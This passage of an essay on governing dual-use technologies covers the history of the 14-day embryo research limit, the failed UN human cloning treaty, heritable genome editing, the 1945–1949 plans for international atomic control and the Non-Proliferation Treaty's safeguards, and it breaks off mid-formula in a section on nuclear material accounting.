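The United States had the same dispute but reached no such settlement. Kheriaty, who opposes the research, recounts the history in *On Embryo-Destructive Research*. In 1979 a federal ethics board endorsed the research in principle, but the board's charter expired before it had approved any projects. Federal funding still required the board's approval, so it was blocked until 1993. Since 1996 the Dickey Amendment, a clause Congress attaches to the annual budget, has forbidden spending federal money on creating or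 destroying embryos for research. It does not restrict privately funded laboratories.

### When the technique caught up

The 14-day rule barely restricted scientists for its first twenty-five years, because embryos seldom survived in a dish for much more than a week. Its survival in that period is therefore weak evidence that anyone was strongly committed to it. The first real test came in 2016, when teams led by Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz in Cambridge and Ali Brivanlou in New York kept embryos alive for twelve or thirteen days and then ended the experiments. The New York team's decision to stop is the stronger evidence of commitment, because it followed professional guidelines that no federal law required it to follow.

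The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British advisory body, observes that scientists now destroy embryos at fourteen days because of the law rather than the limits of their methods. Calls to change the law began as soon as the 2016 results appeared. BioEdge reported at the time that the philosopher John Harris wanted the limit raised to 21 days. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, stopped listing the culture of embryos beyond fourteen days as prohibited work. It advised that reviewers could consider individual projects in countries where law and public opinion allowed this.

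In 2024 the HFEA proposed a new limit of 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the aim was to better understand miscarriage, genetic conditions and early development. Scientists often call the third and fourth weeks a "black box" because the law stops them from watching embryos at that stage and they can rarely obtain tissue from a pregnancy until later. The HFEA considered objections from people who oppose all embryo research and from people who accept the present rule but think scientists should learn more about the two weeks they can already study before the limit is extended.

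The old 14-day compromise gives little guidance here, because its supporters had different reasons for it. People who accepted 14 days because they believe an individual begins with the primitive streak have no reason to accept 28, while those who care only about pain may well accept it, since the nervous system probably starts to function later still. But in 1984 some people concerned only with pain had proposed the closing of the neural tube as a cautious limit, and 28 days would go beyond that.

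An extension would also partly bear out the three dissenters, who predicted that the limit would move. Its supporters can reply that this would not be a slippery slope, because Parliament would be choosing to change the law openly after years of argument. BioEdge's *Rethinking the 14 day rule* reports the bioethicist Sarah Chan's view that the rule is a compromise between different beliefs about moral status, and that the public should debate it again. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that favours an extension, cites two opinion surveys and a public dialogue from 2017 to 2023 as evidence that the British public is open to one.

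By early October 2026 Parliament had not changed the limit. In a House of Lords debate that June, Baroness Deech, a former chair of the HFEA, asked for a select committee on the regulator's proposals, according to PET's *House of Lords debate on fertility treatment regulation*. In its briefing, *House of Lords debate* (2026), the HFEA said that much of the 1990 Act was still fit for purpose but that other parts were increasingly out of date. In July the government said only that it was considering a range of reforms to fertility regulation (Westminster Brief, *IVF Treatment*). The Nuffield Council has been reviewing the limit since early 2025, and its report is expected in autumn 2026, according to the minutes in HFEA (2026).

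Any change to the 14-day limit would make Britain's rule different from those of other countries. BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* lists the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among the countries where researchers keep to the limit. No treaty requires them to, but these countries copied a rule that was easy to understand and, until recently, easy to obey.

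### How the cloning treaty failed

To clone a mammal, a scientist replaces the nucleus of an egg with one from a body cell of the animal to be copied. The resulting embryo has almost the same genes as that animal. Reproductive cloning means transferring a human embryo made this way to a womb to produce a baby. In research cloning, the scientist grows the embryo for a few days, usually to obtain stem cells, and then destroys it.

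France and Germany proposed a United Nations treaty against reproductive cloning in 2001, four years after the announcement of Dolly, the cloned sheep. Almost every government opposed the practice, so they could have agreed to ban it even though their reasons differed. Some thought that making a copy of a person violated human dignity, while for others it was enough that cloned animals often died early or had severe defects.

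The United States, Costa Rica and many other states wanted the treaty to forbid research cloning too. They argued that it creates human life in order to destroy it, and that banning only reproductive cloning would imply approval of research cloning. They also doubted that anyone could enforce the narrower ban, because once laboratories held cloned embryos, a doctor could secretly transfer one to a patient, and no government would then force her to end the pregnancy. Britain, which had legalized research cloning in 2001, would not join a treaty that banned it, and neither would Belgium, China and other states that wanted to keep it available.

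In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted by 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to postpone the matter for two years, which the Assembly later shortened to one. Neither side's draft gained enough support in 2004, and Italy suggested a declaration instead of a treaty. The General Assembly adopted the declaration on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It calls on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life". "Inasmuch as" can mean "because" or "to the extent that", so a government that permits research cloning can claim that the text does not condemn it. Britain voted against the declaration anyway and pointed out that it was not binding.

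The treaty failed because opponents and supporters of research cloning had to vote on a ban they both wanted, on reproductive cloning, together with one they disputed, on research cloning. The possible outcomes were a narrow ban on reproductive cloning, a full ban on both kinds, and no treaty. States that wanted research cloning preferred the narrow ban to no treaty, and no treaty to the full ban. If all the other states had been willing to settle for the narrow ban, it would have passed easily. But a state that thinks the narrow ban licenses the killing of embryos may sincerely prefer no treaty. Another may be willing to accept the narrow ban but withhold its support, hoping that its opponents want the ban badly enough to give up research cloning. Both would vote the same way. The American government stated the principled objection, but some of its allies may have been bargaining.

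Even if a majority had voted for the full ban, the states with the relevant laboratories would have stayed out of the treaty. The Warnock Committee had faced a similar combination of questions and took them one at a time, asking first whether to allow any research, then for how long, and then on which embryos. A member who lost on one question could still influence the next, and Parliament could then make the result binding even on those who had lost.

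Blaming the states that insisted on the full ban is too simple. They considered destroying embryos the more serious wrong, and their only leverage was the other side's wish for a quick treaty. Separating the questions would have given that side everything it wanted.

Vague wording can sometimes achieve what separation does. In 1998 the Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, opened for signature a binding protocol against creating a "human being" genetically identical to another. It left each country to define "human being", so a state that does not consider an early embryo a human being can join and still permit research cloning.

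The United Nations' failure to agree on a cloning treaty may have done little practical harm. Many countries prohibited reproductive cloning in their own laws, and nobody has produced credible evidence of a cloned baby. The procedure is difficult and dangerous, and few people want it. A treaty would have mattered more for a technique that was easier to use and in greater demand.

### Heritable genome editing

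CRISPR, a genome-editing method developed in 2012, lets scientists cut DNA at a chosen place and alter it. Editing a patient's blood cells as a treatment affects only that patient, but changes to sperm, eggs or early embryos are heritable, meaning the resulting child can pass them on.

Many countries had long treated heritable changes to human genes as forbidden. The American academies of science and medicine weakened that taboo in 2017, when they concluded that doctors might one day make such changes to prevent serious disease, under strict controls and after more research. Alta Charo, who co-chaired the academies' committee, said in KEDT's *Scientific Panel Says Editing Heritable Human Genes Could Be OK* (2017) that the technique "might be safe enough to try in the future" and that the committee had ruled out enhancement, such as making healthy children taller or cleverer. Marcy Darnovsky,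 who runs a group critical of genetic technology, doubted that this limit would last and feared that rich parents would buy biological advantages for their children. The committee acknowledged in its report that treatment was hard to separate from enhancement, since a treatment for muscular dystrophy might also strengthen healthy muscles.

In July 2018 the Nuffield Council concluded that heritable editing could be permissible in some circumstances, but it did not recommend an immediate change to British law, which prohibits it (Williams, *Bioethics Council*). Four months later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the CCR5 gene and make the girls resistant to HIV. Their father carried the virus, but clinics could already use IVF to prevent its transmission safely, so the girls faced the risks of editing for very little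 benefit. A third child was born in 2019, and that December a Chinese court sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally.

He Jiankui had claimed that his work met the American academies' criteria, although it plainly did not. The unilateralist's curse describes part of what happened, since one optimistic scientist was enough to override the caution of everyone else in the field. But he also wanted the fame of being first, a motive the model leaves out.

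In March 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists from seven countries, led by the geneticist Eric Lander, called in the journal *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable editing. Lander had praised the academies' report two years earlier. The group proposed that all countries pledge to allow no clinical use for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could go ahead if it gave public notice, took part in international discussion for about two years, and established that its own society broadly agreed. The proposal left out laboratory research on embryos and the treatment of existing patients, and so avoided the mistake of the cloning negotiations. People who would never accept heritable editing and people who only want to make it safe could both support a pause, even if they disagreed about when to end it.

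The US National Institutes of Health supported the call for a moratorium. The leaders of the American academies and Britain's Royal Society did not endorse one, and instead set up an international commission to work out what a responsible first use would require. Other scientists replied that a moratorium would add little where the law already forbade the practice, and would hardly stop someone willing to work in secret. Some also feared that a pause would be hard to lift. Lander's group answered the first objection by saying that a voluntary pledge by governments would be clearer than scientists' existing statements, some of which He Jiankui had read as permission.

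In May 2025 several organisations in the gene-therapy field, including the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium on heritable genome editing, arguing that it was unsafe and met few medical needs. They also had an interest in keeping their treatments for patients separate from a practice that could provoke a public backlash. By the end of 2025, however, at least two American companies, Manhattan Genomics and Preventive, had announced plans to develop embryo editing. Preventive had raised about 30 million dollars from investors. Its founder said that the company would publish its research and would not attempt a pregnancy unless the method proved safe. The founder thus accepted safety as a condition, but not the ten-year wait or any test of public consent.

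Few countries would allow these companies to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A 2020 survey by the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it. China has since made it a crime. Since 2015, the US Congress has used the annual budget to stop the drug regulator from considering applications for trials of the procedure. A binding European convention of 1997 prohibits both heritable changes and the creation of embryos for research, but Britain has never signed it.

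British law again permits research on edited embryos but forbids transferring them to a womb. A Cambridge team used a precise form of editing to switch off a gene called NANOG in donated embryos and found that the cells from which the body develops then failed to form. RMF24's *Odkryto gen kluczowy dla rozwoju ludzkiego embrionu* reported that the embryos lived for at most six and a half days under the supervision of regulators. Such work also makes the forbidden step easier, so the prohibition has to hold at the point of transfer.

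### Do expert committees decide too much?

Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the relations between science and democracy, object to how expert bodies have handled genome editing. In *CRISPR Democracy* (2015), written with the biomedical engineer Krishanu Saha, they argue that scientists modeled their approach on the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where molecular biologists drew up safety rules for their own experiments. In their view, this approach lets experts define the problem first, usually as physical risk, so the debate shifts from whether anyone should alter future generations to when it will be safe enough. The public joins in after the experts have settled the aim and can comment only on the conditions. In 2018 Jasanoff and Hurlbut proposed a global observatory that would collect views from many cultures and religions before scientists set the agenda.

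Charo's remark about safety fits this description quite well, and so does the later commission, which was asked to describe a route to clinical use rather than consider whether anyone should pursue it. But the academies refused to allow enhancement on openly moral grounds.

The charge is only partly true of the Warnock Committee. It said openly that the status of the embryo was a moral question, and that matters of ultimate value cannot be proved. But its use of a biological marker made its compromise look more scientific than it was. In the campaign that followed, supporters of embryo research began calling the embryo before fourteen days a "pre-embryo". The word made a moral boundary sound like a scientific discovery, and opponents objected to it for that reason.

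Defenders of expert committees can cite the Warnock committee. Its members openly disagreed, gave their reasons, and printed their dissents in full, and an elected Parliament then debated for six years before deciding. A public meeting could hardly have drafted the rule. Cave, in *The Warnock Report on Human Fertilisation and Embryology (1984)*, judges that the report has held up well and offers a model for other ethically contentious sciences. According to PET's *Science and technology report opens debate on assisted reproduction laws*, a later parliamentary review also found the report's foundations sound, including its view that embryos should have some protection but not human rights. This record is somewhat less impressive because, for most of the time since the report, no scientist could have broken the fourteen-day limit.

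The observatory has its own weakness, which is that nobody has said how to tell when enough people have spoken, or what should happen if they still disagree, as the governments at the United Nations did after four years. Britain is now trying public deliberation on a smaller scale. In February 2026 the Nuffield Council began a citizens' summit at which more than a hundred members of the public would discuss the fourteen-day rule (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, *Citizens' summit to explore public views on future of the 14-day rule*). They are taking part before the council makes its recommendations, which partly answers Jasanoff and Hurlbut's objection. However, the council chose the question, and Parliament will decide how to respond to their views.

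## The failed plan for international control of atomic energy, 1945-1949

Countries can keep different laws on embryo research without endangering one another, but after Hiroshima every government had reason to worry about atomic research in other countries. In November 1945 the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada declared that there could be no adequate military defence against the bomb and that no single country could keep a monopoly on it. Stalin agreed in December to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it in January 1946.

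The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, then proposed to place the dangerous parts of the technology under an international body and eventually to give up its own weapons. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) study the episode with later technologies such as AI in mind. They find it amazing that the idea got so far, and attribute this to the recent war, widespread fear of another, and the prestige of the atomic scientists, most of whom supported international control.

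### An owner instead of inspectors

To prepare the American position, the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second-ranking official. The committee handed the work to five consultants, chaired by David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Another of the five was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. After seven weeks they produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*).

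The Acheson-Lilienthal Report's unanimous conclusion was that banning the bomb and sending inspectors to check would not work. Peaceful and military programmes share the same early stages, since both need uranium and a reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for a bomb. If countries could run such plants on a promise not to make weapons, inspectors would have to work out what the owners intended. One enrichment plant might need 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also have to know as much as the people they were watching, but few able scientists would want a career in looking for other people's bad faith. Each government would also suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat.

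The consultants saw a solution because only uranium could start a chain reaction, and rich deposits of it seemed to occur in relatively few places. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and of thorium, a metal that reactors can turn into bomb material. It would also run the refineries, the enrichment plants and the reactors that made plutonium, and do all research on atomic explosives.

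Under this arrangement, only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, so any other uranium mine would be a "red light", whatever its owner said it was for. The consultants thus dealt with the dual-use problem by taking the whole ambiguous stage of the work out of national control. They also expected that doing its own research would attract better staff to the Authority than police work would, and keep it informed about new ways to make a bomb.

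Countries and companies could do the rest under licence. They could use radioactive materials in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate power with "denatured" fuel, which contained another isotope meant to make it useless in a bomb. The consultants admitted that a country could remove this isotope, but thought it would need two or three years to turn the fuel from one power reactor into a few weapons. Other scientists soon doubted this. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), General Leslie Groves, the head of the wartime bomb project, convened experts to assess how much safety denaturing offered. Later experience did not support the idea, so the plan could not separate safe work from dangerous work as clearly as it needed to.

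The Authority could not have defended its plants against the countries they stood in, so the consultants wanted it to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries. If one government seized those on its territory, others could take over the ones on theirs, and no country would have a head start. Governments would have needed rather little trust in one another once the system was complete.

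### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress liked, to present an American plan to the UN commission. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal Report and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) records. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, put forward a rival treaty.

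| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work | The Authority owns and runs all of it, including uranium mines | The Authority runs the most dangerous plants; private firms mine and refine | States keep their own plants; a UN committee watches over the treaty |
| First step | The Authority takes control of raw materials | A survey of resources, including Soviet ones | All states ban the bomb |
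| American bombs | Given up late, on a date left to negotiation | Given up at the end | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Violations | Other states get an early warning and respond | "Immediate, swift, and sure punishment", with no veto | Each state punishes offenders under its own law; the veto stays |

Baruch's concession to private mining weakened the best feature of the original plan. If companies could lawfully mine uranium, the existence of a mine would no longer be a warning by itself, and inspectors would again have to check where the ore went.

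The public argument was mostly about the veto, which lets any of the five permanent members of the Security Council block a decision. Baruch wanted to abolish it for atomic matters so that no violator could use it to avoid punishment. The columnist Walter Lippmann and Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, thought this pointless because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whether or not the Council had voted. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto had little strategic value, and add that Baruch had told Americans so often how much the issue mattered that he could hardly give way.

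The veto mattered to the Soviet Union partly because the United States and its friends had a safe majority at the United Nations. A Soviet physicist who advised the delegation predicted that any international authority would probably be American in practice. By giving up the veto, the Soviet government would have agreed in advance to let this majority punish it, possibly with atomic bombs. Unlike the outvoted citizens Waldron describes, Soviet delegates shared no political community with the majority and had little prospect of winning a later vote.

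Gromyko's proposal had the opposite weakness, because hardly anything would have stopped a government from breaking it. The Dutch delegate, Eelco van Kleffens, replied by listing earlier bans that had failed, including one on poisoning wells (*Soviet's Proposal*). In July Gromyko told a committee that critics had misread him and that the Security Council could impose sanctions on violators (N.Z. Press Association, *Atomic Energy Control*). But he said that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control.

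### Who gives up what first

Even if both governments had wanted the finished system, they would have had to build it from very unequal positions. The United States had bombs, factories and trained people, while the Soviet Union had a large army and its secrets. Wallace compared these secrets to two cards, the state of Soviet atomic research and the size of Soviet uranium deposits. He complained that Baruch was asking the Soviet Union to show both before the United States decided whether to go on playing.

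Under the sequence Baruch proposed, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to a survey while the United States kept its bombs and went on making more. If the United States had then pulled out, it would have lost little and learned where the Soviet mines and plants were. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Soviet leaders also had reason to fear an attack after the survey. While the United States was the only country with the bomb, several American generals, including Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force to keep the Soviet Union from getting it. American planners were hampered partly by a lack of information about targets, which a survey would have provided.

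The Soviet sequence would have exposed the United States instead. The Americans would have had to destroy their bombs within three months, before anyone could be sure that the Soviet Union was not building its own. They had sent most of their troops home and were relying on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe.

The usual remedy for such a deadlock is to divide the exchange into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other stops. In November 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had organised American wartime research, proposed starting with basic science, then moving on to inspections and a gradual exchange of technical information, and finally converting the bombs to peaceful uses. But the two sides' concessions were hard to divide into matching steps. The United States could rebuild a dismantled bomb as long as it had the factories, but once the Soviet Union had revealed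 the location of a plant, it could not take that information back. The two governments also disagreed about what each step was worth. Many American officials thought they were giving away a lead of ten or twenty years, while Stalin expected to catch up.

Barnard and colleagues had left the order of steps to the diplomats. They thought the order might decide whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it would work. They also assured American readers that if the plan collapsed halfway, the United States would still be ahead, since its plants would remain on its own soil. This argument suited Washington, but the prospect of a continued American lead gave Moscow a reason to object.

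Verification was a further problem, and no timetable could have solved it. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them where to strike, and the Soviet Union could have protected its plants only by limiting what inspectors saw. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine a scheme that would have given the United States enough information without the Soviet Union seeing it as a threat to its existence.

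### Bohr's open world

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had wanted to start by reducing secrecy. In 1944, while the bomb was still being built, he met Churchill and Roosevelt and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin talks on controlling it. He warned of an arms race and called for a complete exchange of information, cooperation among scientists, and some guarantee of common security. In a 1950 open letter to the United Nations, he made a broader plea for an "open world", in which people everywhere could learn about conditions in every other country.

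Bohr reasoned that governments arm against what they cannot see. If they could all see one another's laboratories and factories, none could prepare a surprise, and the fear that drives an arms race would lessen. An early American offer would also have been more persuasive, because the United States would have been sharing something its rivals had not yet discovered.

Niels Bohr left his meeting with Roosevelt believing he had made an impression, but he had mainly led the president to suspect him of being a security risk. Soviet spies were already inside the project, so secrecy did more to keep American officials from thinking about control before the bomb was used than to keep Stalin from learning about it. Little serious planning took place until after Hiroshima.

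Bohr's proposal was weak because it asked more of Stalin than Baruch later did. Baruch's survey of uranium would have let foreigners into mines and plants. Bohr wanted an open world, which would have let foreigners and their newspapers in everywhere. Stalin opposed foreign missions of any kind, and by scientific exchange he meant getting information out of the Americans. Bohr's 1944 memorandum also did not explain how anyone would check that a country was hiding nothing. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report adopted a milder form of his idea, which would have ended all atomic secrecy, but on a schedule. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures might save a well-equipped country as much as a year in a five-year programme to build a bomb.

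### The vote and the Soviet test

Neither side compromised in the six months after Baruch's speech, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 30 December 1946 the commission approved the essentials of his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, so everyone understood the abstentions as a veto. Talks continued until 1948, when the United States proposed suspending the commission's work.

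The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Groves had usually predicted that it would take twenty. He was counting on an American effort to buy up the world's high-grade uranium, but uranium was harder to keep from other countries than he thought. He kept the effort so secret that few people could question his estimate. Bush and the chemist James Conant had come much closer in September 1944, when they warned that other countries could catch up within four years. Britain tested a bomb in 1952, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear warheads.

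### Why the plan failed

The simplest explanation for the plan's failure is that neither government sincerely wanted international control. After August 1945 Stalin committed himself to building a bomb, and forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given it up. Truman's administration had lost hope of an agreement by the middle of 1946 and kept negotiating largely so that the Soviet Union would get the blame. Baruch and his team preferred no agreement to one that required further concessions.

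Historians disagree about how cynical the American offer was from the start. Shane Maddock, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite for the harshest view, discusses the possibility that Baruch designed his plan as propaganda. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls it "an early, serious attempt" at control. Both views could be partly right, since the consultants plainly believed in their scheme, but Baruch, who rewrote it, may not have. The Soviet record is thinner. Documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely, but they do not show that either man thought an agreement was possible or even desirable.

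Distrust grew quickly in early 1946, with a Soviet spy scandal in February and quarrels over Iran and Turkey. Historians disagree about how much the spying changed American policy. Secrecy did more obvious damage within the American government. In January 1946 military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. Officials who believed in a large arsenal and a long monopoly saw little reason to bargain either away.

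Domestic politics made matters worse. Truman picked Baruch to satisfy Congress and soon regretted it, and the scientists spent much of 1946 fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home instead of studying the international plan. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that a better negotiator and better information would have saved the plan. They consider its failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes would each have been enough. Better intelligence might even have led to war, because a president who knew how close the Soviets were to having a bomb might have attacked first. Still, the causes they identify are not independent, since secrecy contributed to the overconfidence that weakened support for a deal. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in late 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

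Differences in values explain less of the plan's failure than the language of the time suggests. In 1944 and 1945 Henry Stimson, the American Secretary of War, wanted to trade atomic information for a more liberal Soviet system. But he had dropped the idea by September 1945, and neither American plan required such a change. The problem of which steps to take first would have arisen between any two rivals if only one had the bomb. Rawls's truce between states needs terms that neither would gain by breaking, and in 1946 one side would have gained by breaking them whatever the order of steps.

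The United States also ended its atomic cooperation with Britain, even though the two countries shared most of their political values and had built the bomb together. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed to continue the cooperation, but Truman ignored their agreement when he found out about it. An American law of August 1946 cut off the exchange of atomic secrets with allies and rivals alike, and Britain then built its own bomb.

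The clash between the American and Soviet social systems helped determine which country's bomb Americans feared. No American general proposed bombing British reactors. The clash also made inspection a much greater threat to the Soviet dictatorship, which depended on keeping foreigners out. The Non-Proliferation Treaty later left reactors in national hands under international inspection, an arrangement close to the one Barnard and colleagues had rejected as hopeless.

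## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspections

In December 1953 President Eisenhower told the United Nations that the United States wanted to share nuclear technology for peaceful use. The Soviet Union and Britain had tested bombs by then, so secrecy no longer protected an American monopoly. Under his programme, Atoms for Peace, other countries could have reactors if they promised not to use them for weapons and let outsiders inspect them. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, made this exchange a general rule, and nearly every country has since joined.

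### Atoms for Peace

The United States published much of its reactor science, trained foreign scientists, and supplied dozens of countries with small research reactors and the uranium to run them. It kept its bomb designs and enrichment methods secret but released the chemistry of reprocessing, which separates plutonium from used reactor fuel and so can also provide material for a bomb. Recipients had to promise to use this help peacefully, and most had to admit inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in 1957, gradually took over the inspections.

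This was managed openness on a large scale, but Fuhrmann's *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, a study of civil nuclear agreements between 1950 and 2000, found very little sign that concern about proliferation guided suppliers' choice of recipients. It found that countries mostly helped their allies and the enemies of their enemies, and that democracies also favoured other democracies.

American officials expected the programme to give them influence. In 1957 the National Security Council argued that American leadership in civil nuclear technology would make other countries more willing to accept inspection. A country that depends on foreign fuel could lose its supply if it breaks its promise.

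### The terms of the treaty

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), has only eleven articles. Under Article IX, countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states, and all others can join only as non-nuclear-weapon states. Five countries qualify as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China.

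The non-nuclear states promise never to make or acquire nuclear explosives (Article II) and to accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities (Article III). In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and information. The nuclear states promise not to help anyone else acquire nuclear weapons. Under Article VI, every party also agrees to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

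These promises differ in precision. An inspector can find out whether a country has diverted plutonium, but Article VI requires only negotiation and sets no date or number of warheads. It is a broad formula of the kind Sunstein described.

Any party may leave the treaty on three months' notice if, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests.

### Why rivals signed, and why many resent the terms

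A forum of historians, H-Diplo/ISSF (2015), emphasised that the two superpowers had colluded on the treaty, without any noble purpose. It found the usual account too simple. In that account, the non-nuclear states gave up the bomb in exchange for technology and a promise of disarmament. The Soviet Union chiefly wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from West Germany. It objected for years to a plan for a shared NATO nuclear force, and the negotiations moved ahead once the United States dropped the plan. The United States feared that more nuclear powers would mean more crises it could not control. Capitalists and communists could therefore support the same rule despite their other disagreements.

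Non-nuclear states joined the treaty for other reasons. Many could not have afforded a bomb and were glad to see their neighbours renounce it. Some wanted reactors, and others thought nuclear weapons immoral. Each state that went without a bomb also made it easier for its neighbours to do the same, but only if they could trust the inspections.

Resentment of the treaty is mainly about fairness. India, which never joined, has long objected that the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons because they tested them early, and Indian officials have called this nuclear apartheid. The treaty also requires inspections only in non-nuclear states and lets any of the five nuclear states block an amendment. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, so the non-nuclear states can no longer threaten to let it expire.

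Defenders reply that a treaty requiring the five to disarm first would never have existed, and that a country gains from its neighbours' restraint whether or not the Americans and Russians disarm. That explains why governments stay in the treaty, but it does not address the objection that all states are entitled to equal rights. The five can also point out that the world has about 12,000 warheads today, down from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, but those cuts came mostly from American and Russian decisions and agreements around the end of the Cold War.

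### India's test and the suppliers' response

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied in the 1950s, with heavy water from the United States. Both suppliers had obtained a promise of peaceful use, but no inspectors had the right to check the reactor.

India said that the explosion was peaceful. The claim had some plausibility, because American and Soviet engineers were studying how to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosives. Article V of the NPT promised non-nuclear states the benefits of such explosions at a low price. But the nuclear states would have supplied the devices, because nobody can distinguish a peaceful nuclear explosive from a bomb. India had not signed the treaty, and its agreement with Canada did not specify whether "peaceful" covered an explosion.

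The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees on conditions for nuclear trade. During the 1970s the United States also opposed sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that in each case it at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or tightening the safeguards. From 1978 American law required a buyer to accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself, and the suppliers adopted the same condition in 1992. In 2008, at American urging, they exempted India from this condition, which gave it much of the trade that other countries had obtained by renouncing nuclear weapons.

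### Did civil assistance spread the bomb?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) studied more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the odds. Such help gives a country skills and equipment that make a bomb cheaper to build, which matters when its leaders later feel threatened.

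Several scholars, including Matthew Kroenig, answered him in the same journal (see Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*). In his research, Kroenig emphasises a narrower category he calls sensitive assistance, which covers enrichment technology, reprocessing technology and bomb designs. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in such data, because a government already considering a bomb has an extra reason to sign civil nuclear agreements.

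Miller asked whether building nuclear power stations makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons. For each year from 1954 to 2000, he recorded whether each country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year.

| Country's situation that year | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor operating | 5,606 | 0.25% |
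| Power reactor operating | 592 | 0.17% |
| No power reactor operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| Power reactor operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

The last two rows seem to support Fuhrmann, but the percentages are based on only fifteen programmes, eleven in countries without a reactor and four in countries with one. The four include Iran, although work on its reactor had stopped when its weapons programme began. Without Iran, the difference is no longer close to statistical significance.

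Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After adjusting for this, Miller estimated that having a reactor built or under construction raised the odds by about 40%, but he could not distinguish this from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplied the odds by about seven. In seven of his nine statistical models, countries with nuclear power were slightly less likely to seek weapons. Among countries that did seek them, four of the nine with a nuclear energy programme succeeded, compared with three of the eight without one. With so few cases, Miller could have missed a moderate effect, but a large one is unlikely.

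Miller suggested two reasons why nuclear power adds so little risk. Foreign suppliers, spies and inspectors watch a nuclear power programme closely, so a parallel weapons programme is harder to hide. A country with nuclear power stations is also more vulnerable to sanctions. When he wrote, thirty-one countries had nuclear power, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

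Miller and Fuhrmann may both be right, because they measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power reactor. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, a type Miller left out. Training and small reactors may spread the ability to make a bomb, while a power industry makes a country more dependent on its suppliers. Miller attributes the restraining effect of that dependence largely to rules made by governments that feared proliferation, so his findings do not support sharing the technology without conditions.

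### How safeguards work

A country first declares all its nuclear material to the IAEA and supplies the design of each plant that will handle it. Inspectors visit each plant to confirm that it matches the design. They and the operator agree on where staff will measure everything that enters or leaves.

The operator then keeps accounts, much as a shop keeps track of its stock. At the end of each period, the material unaccounted for is

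M = B + I − O − E,

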